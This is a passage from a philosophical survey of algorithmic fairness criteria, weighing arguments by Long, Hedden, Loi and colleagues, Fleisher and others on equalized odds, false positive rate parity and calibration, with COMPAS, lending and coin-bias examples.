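To support step 2, Long imagines officials giving cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal FPRs would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while equally risky white defendants got the money.

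This case has almost the same structure as Loi and colleagues' school example, from which they draw the opposite conclusion. Long holds that two people with the same estimated risk should get the same treatment, whereas Loi and colleagues hold that two people with the same actual need should have the same prospects, even though nobody can identify them in advance. When base rates differ, these two principles usually require different decisions.

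Long thinks the second idea gets its appeal from a different kind of case. Suppose that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip, everyone knows who they are, and only 120 can go. Each of these 150 people should have the same 20% chance of missing out. (Long prints 25%, but 30 of 150 is 20%.) A lottery that favored women would clearly be unfair. In prediction, however, the decision maker doesn't know who is short enough, so she can't simply give those people equal chances.

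Loi and colleagues can accept this. They intend their principle for judging procedures, often after the outcomes are known, and a procedure can be unfair even if nobody could have identified its victims when it was used.

### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's predictor is fair but deny that it resembles ordinary algorithms. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and we could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. We can't release a defendant a thousand times, so we estimate the risk from other people's records. The argument is:

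1. Some predictions about a person use only data about that person, while others use data about other people.
2. Hedden's example is of the kind that uses only the person's own data.
3. Most machine learning, including COMPAS, uses data about other people.
4. The difference matters morally, because predictions from other people's records may violate a person's right to be treated as an individual.
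5. A condition that is unnecessary for predictions in general may still be necessary for predictions based on other people.
6. So Hedden has not shown that data scientists can disregard equal error rates.

They give the analogy of someone who claims that whales are healthy only if they are blue. A healthy red whale refutes this claim about whales in general, but one type of whale may still have to be blue to be healthy.

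In a summary also titled *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) adds that the right to be treated as an individual is not absolute. Predictions from other people's data can be acceptable if, for instance, they prevent a greater harm. Such predictions should also be fair, and error rates may help to check whether they are.

Fleisher replies with a modified version of the coin example. A factory makes the coins in runs, all coins in a run have the same bias, and each coin's label is based on how other coins in its run landed. The labels now use data about other people's coins, but the predictor still seems fair.

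This is a good reply to the claim that using other people's data makes the difference. But Fleisher assumes that coins from the same run are identical, so the average for the run is also the true chance for each coin. A lender can't assume this about people with the same score, and what is missing from her data may affect one group more than another. A stronger objection is therefore that the labels in Hedden's example are complete and accurate, whatever their source, which makes it a poor guide to algorithms with incomplete data.

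Loi and colleagues reply instead that they require equal prospects only between socially salient groups, which the rooms are not. This protects their principle, but someone who finds Hedden's predictor fair may ask why it would become unfair if the rooms happened to contain people of different races. The choice of J helps answer this. Whether a coin lands heads is pure luck, so it gives nobody a special claim to a prediction of heads. If claims don't depend on the outcome, fair equality of chances doesn't require equalized odds.

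### Replacing the outcome with a chance

If luck affects the outcome, a defender of equalized odds can base claims on something already settled when the decision is made. On this approach, an applicant is qualified if her objective chance of repaying is above the level that justifies a loan. The revised criterion requires the chance of approval to be the same in every group for qualified applicants, and the same in every group for unqualified applicants.

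Hedden's predictor satisfies this version because everyone with a coin above 0.5 counts as qualified, and the predictor classifies all of them correctly in both rooms. The infra-marginality objection also no longer applies if the lender's scores are the true chances. At a threshold of 0.5, she approves every qualified applicant and refuses every unqualified one in both groups, although the ordinary TPRs are 80% and 37.5%.

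Real scores are rarely that good. Suppose that, of the 320 people in group B with a score of 0.30, 64 really have a 90% chance of repaying and 256 have a 15% chance. Overall, 30% of them still repay, so the score is calibrated. If every score in group A matches the applicant's true chance of repaying, the lender approves all 500 qualified applicants in group A but only 100 of the 164 in group B, or 61%. The revised criterion therefore detects an unfairness that calibration misses, and a calibrated score can still violate it.

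But nobody observes these chances. The records for group B would look the same if all 320 applicants had a 30% chance. An auditor can check ordinary equalized odds from two complete confusion tables, but to check the revised version she needs better information about individuals or a model of their chances.

The revision also weakens the link with equal benefit. Suppose again that the lender's scores are the true chances, so she approves all the qualified applicants. With the lending weights, a loan to someone with a chance r of repaying has an expected utility of 15r − 5, which is 9.25 at 95% and 5.5 at 70%. A larger share of the qualified applicants in group A are at 95%. The average expected utility for qualified applicants is therefore 7 in group A and 6.25 in group B, even though they have equal chances of approval.

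### Comparisons with ordinary decisions

Hedden and Long both treat calibration as a better candidate for a requirement of fairness than equal error rates. One test is whether we would also require calibration of decisions that people make without an algorithm. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that there is no reason to judge algorithms differently. It therefore rejects calibration as a necessary condition and does not object in principle to correcting unequal false positive rates. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define algorithmic fairness.

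Suppose that when a candidate impresses a manager at interview, her judgment is right 80% of the time for local candidates and 70% of the time for candidates from abroad, because she knows less about foreign schools. Many people would tell her to learn more but wouldn't call her unfair. They might say the same if her error rates differed between the groups, so the example can count against requiring equal error rates as well as against requiring equally reliable good impressions.

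Fleisher offers a counterexample to the claim that calibration is necessary for fairness. A city gives every house the highest priority for lead removal, because missing a poisoned house is terrible and treating a safe one is cheap. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to a different probability of lead paint in different groups, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. Equalized odds holds because everyone gets the positive decision.

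In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion and that questions of distributive justice are separate. If he is right, showing that equalized odds gives equal benefit doesn't by itself show that it is part of procedural fairness. Loi and colleagues instead connect procedural fairness to distributive justice, because their test of a procedure starts from a theory of just outcomes.

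### Arguments about one error rate and about both

Because Long codes the worse grade as positive, his arguments against FPR parity would be arguments against equality of opportunity in lending.

| Argument | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Fair equality of chances | Both parities, if people with either outcome have claims |
| Hellman's error ratio | The balance between the errors, not either rate alone |
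| Hedden's coins | Both parities |
| Infra-marginality | Both parities |
| Filbert's complaint | FPR parity, in Long's coding |
| Long's threshold argument | FPR parity, in Long's coding |

Long says analogous arguments apply to false negative rates, but the grading example doesn't contain one. The teacher gives an A to 2 of the 10 B papers in section 1 and 4 of the 20 in section 2, so the false negative rate is 20% in both. Students who get an undeserved A also have little reason to complain, so an analogous argument would need a case where a false negative harms someone.

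The threshold argument doesn't extend directly to equalized odds either, because changing one threshold can equalize one rate but usually leaves the other unequal. In the lending example, equalized odds would require better predictions for group B or less accurate decisions for group A. Someone who objects to equalized odds therefore also has to consider cases where the lender complies by improving her predictions.

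### How much evidence a gap provides

Even if equal error rates aren't necessary for fairness, a gap can still be evidence. Fleisher relies on a standard idea about evidence, that an observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis makes the observation likely. For an auditor, the useful quantity is

P(gap ∣ unfair procedure) / P(gap ∣ fair procedure).

If the ratio is close to 1, she learns very little from finding a gap. Suppose she knows that base rates differ and that the lender applies one threshold to a calibrated score. Under the assumptions of Camp's theorem, a gap would appear even if the lender had done nothing wrong. If the chance of a gap is 99% under an unfair procedure and 95% under a fair one, the ratio is only 1.04. If the groups have similar distributions of risk, those chances might be 60% and 5%, and the ratio would be 12.

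The auditor therefore learns more by comparing the observed gap with the one that the risk distributions would produce under a fair procedure. An observed gap that is much larger, or in the opposite direction, is stronger evidence of a problem in the lender's data, scores or thresholds.

Fleisher thinks that if the whole criminal justice system were fair, Black and white defendants would have roughly equal false positive rates, so unequal rates are evidence of injustice somewhere in that system. Long agrees that unequal rates can be a symptom of underlying inequality. The algorithm need not be the source in either case, since it could be calibrated and accurately reflect differences that earlier injustice produced.

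Other facts can cancel this evidence of unfairness. Fleisher describes a case from Castro in which officials give free anger management counseling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men commit more violent crimes, so men who would not have been violent are more likely to get counseling than women who would not have been. The gap no longer looks unfair once we know that the counseling is a benefit and that its aim is to prevent violence.

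### Equal error rates as a constraint

We can have evidence that a procedure is unfair without knowing how to repair it. Officials could equalize COMPAS's FPRs by giving white defendants higher risk scores, but this would cause more unnecessary detention and help no Black defendant. Fleisher calls this form of levelling down "news management" because it changes the evidence of unfairness but not its cause. In a variation of the counseling case, Castro imagines lowering the standard for labeling women high risk until the FPRs match. He considers this unfair because it burdens some women to make up for men's behavior.

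Whether a constraint helps depends on what caused the gap in error rates and how the decision maker closes it. If a lender predicts badly for group B because she has little data about it, collecting more data can narrow the gap. If the gap comes from real differences in risk, constraining the model does not change them.

Different thresholds can still be justified for other reasons. Long allows them when mistakes harm one group more, and sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities. A high FPR can add to the harm, since each unnecessary detention may do more damage in a community that already has many. A higher threshold for Black defendants would then reduce the FPR gap, but its purpose would be to reduce harm, and the best thresholds would not necessarily make the rates equal.

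The remedy may also be outside the algorithm. Hedden gives the example of a city that wants to charge drivers for using busy roads but worries about the cost to poorer people. It could exempt them, but he thinks it would do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, officials could leave a risk score unchanged and reform the criminal justice system, pay reparations, or change how judges use the score.
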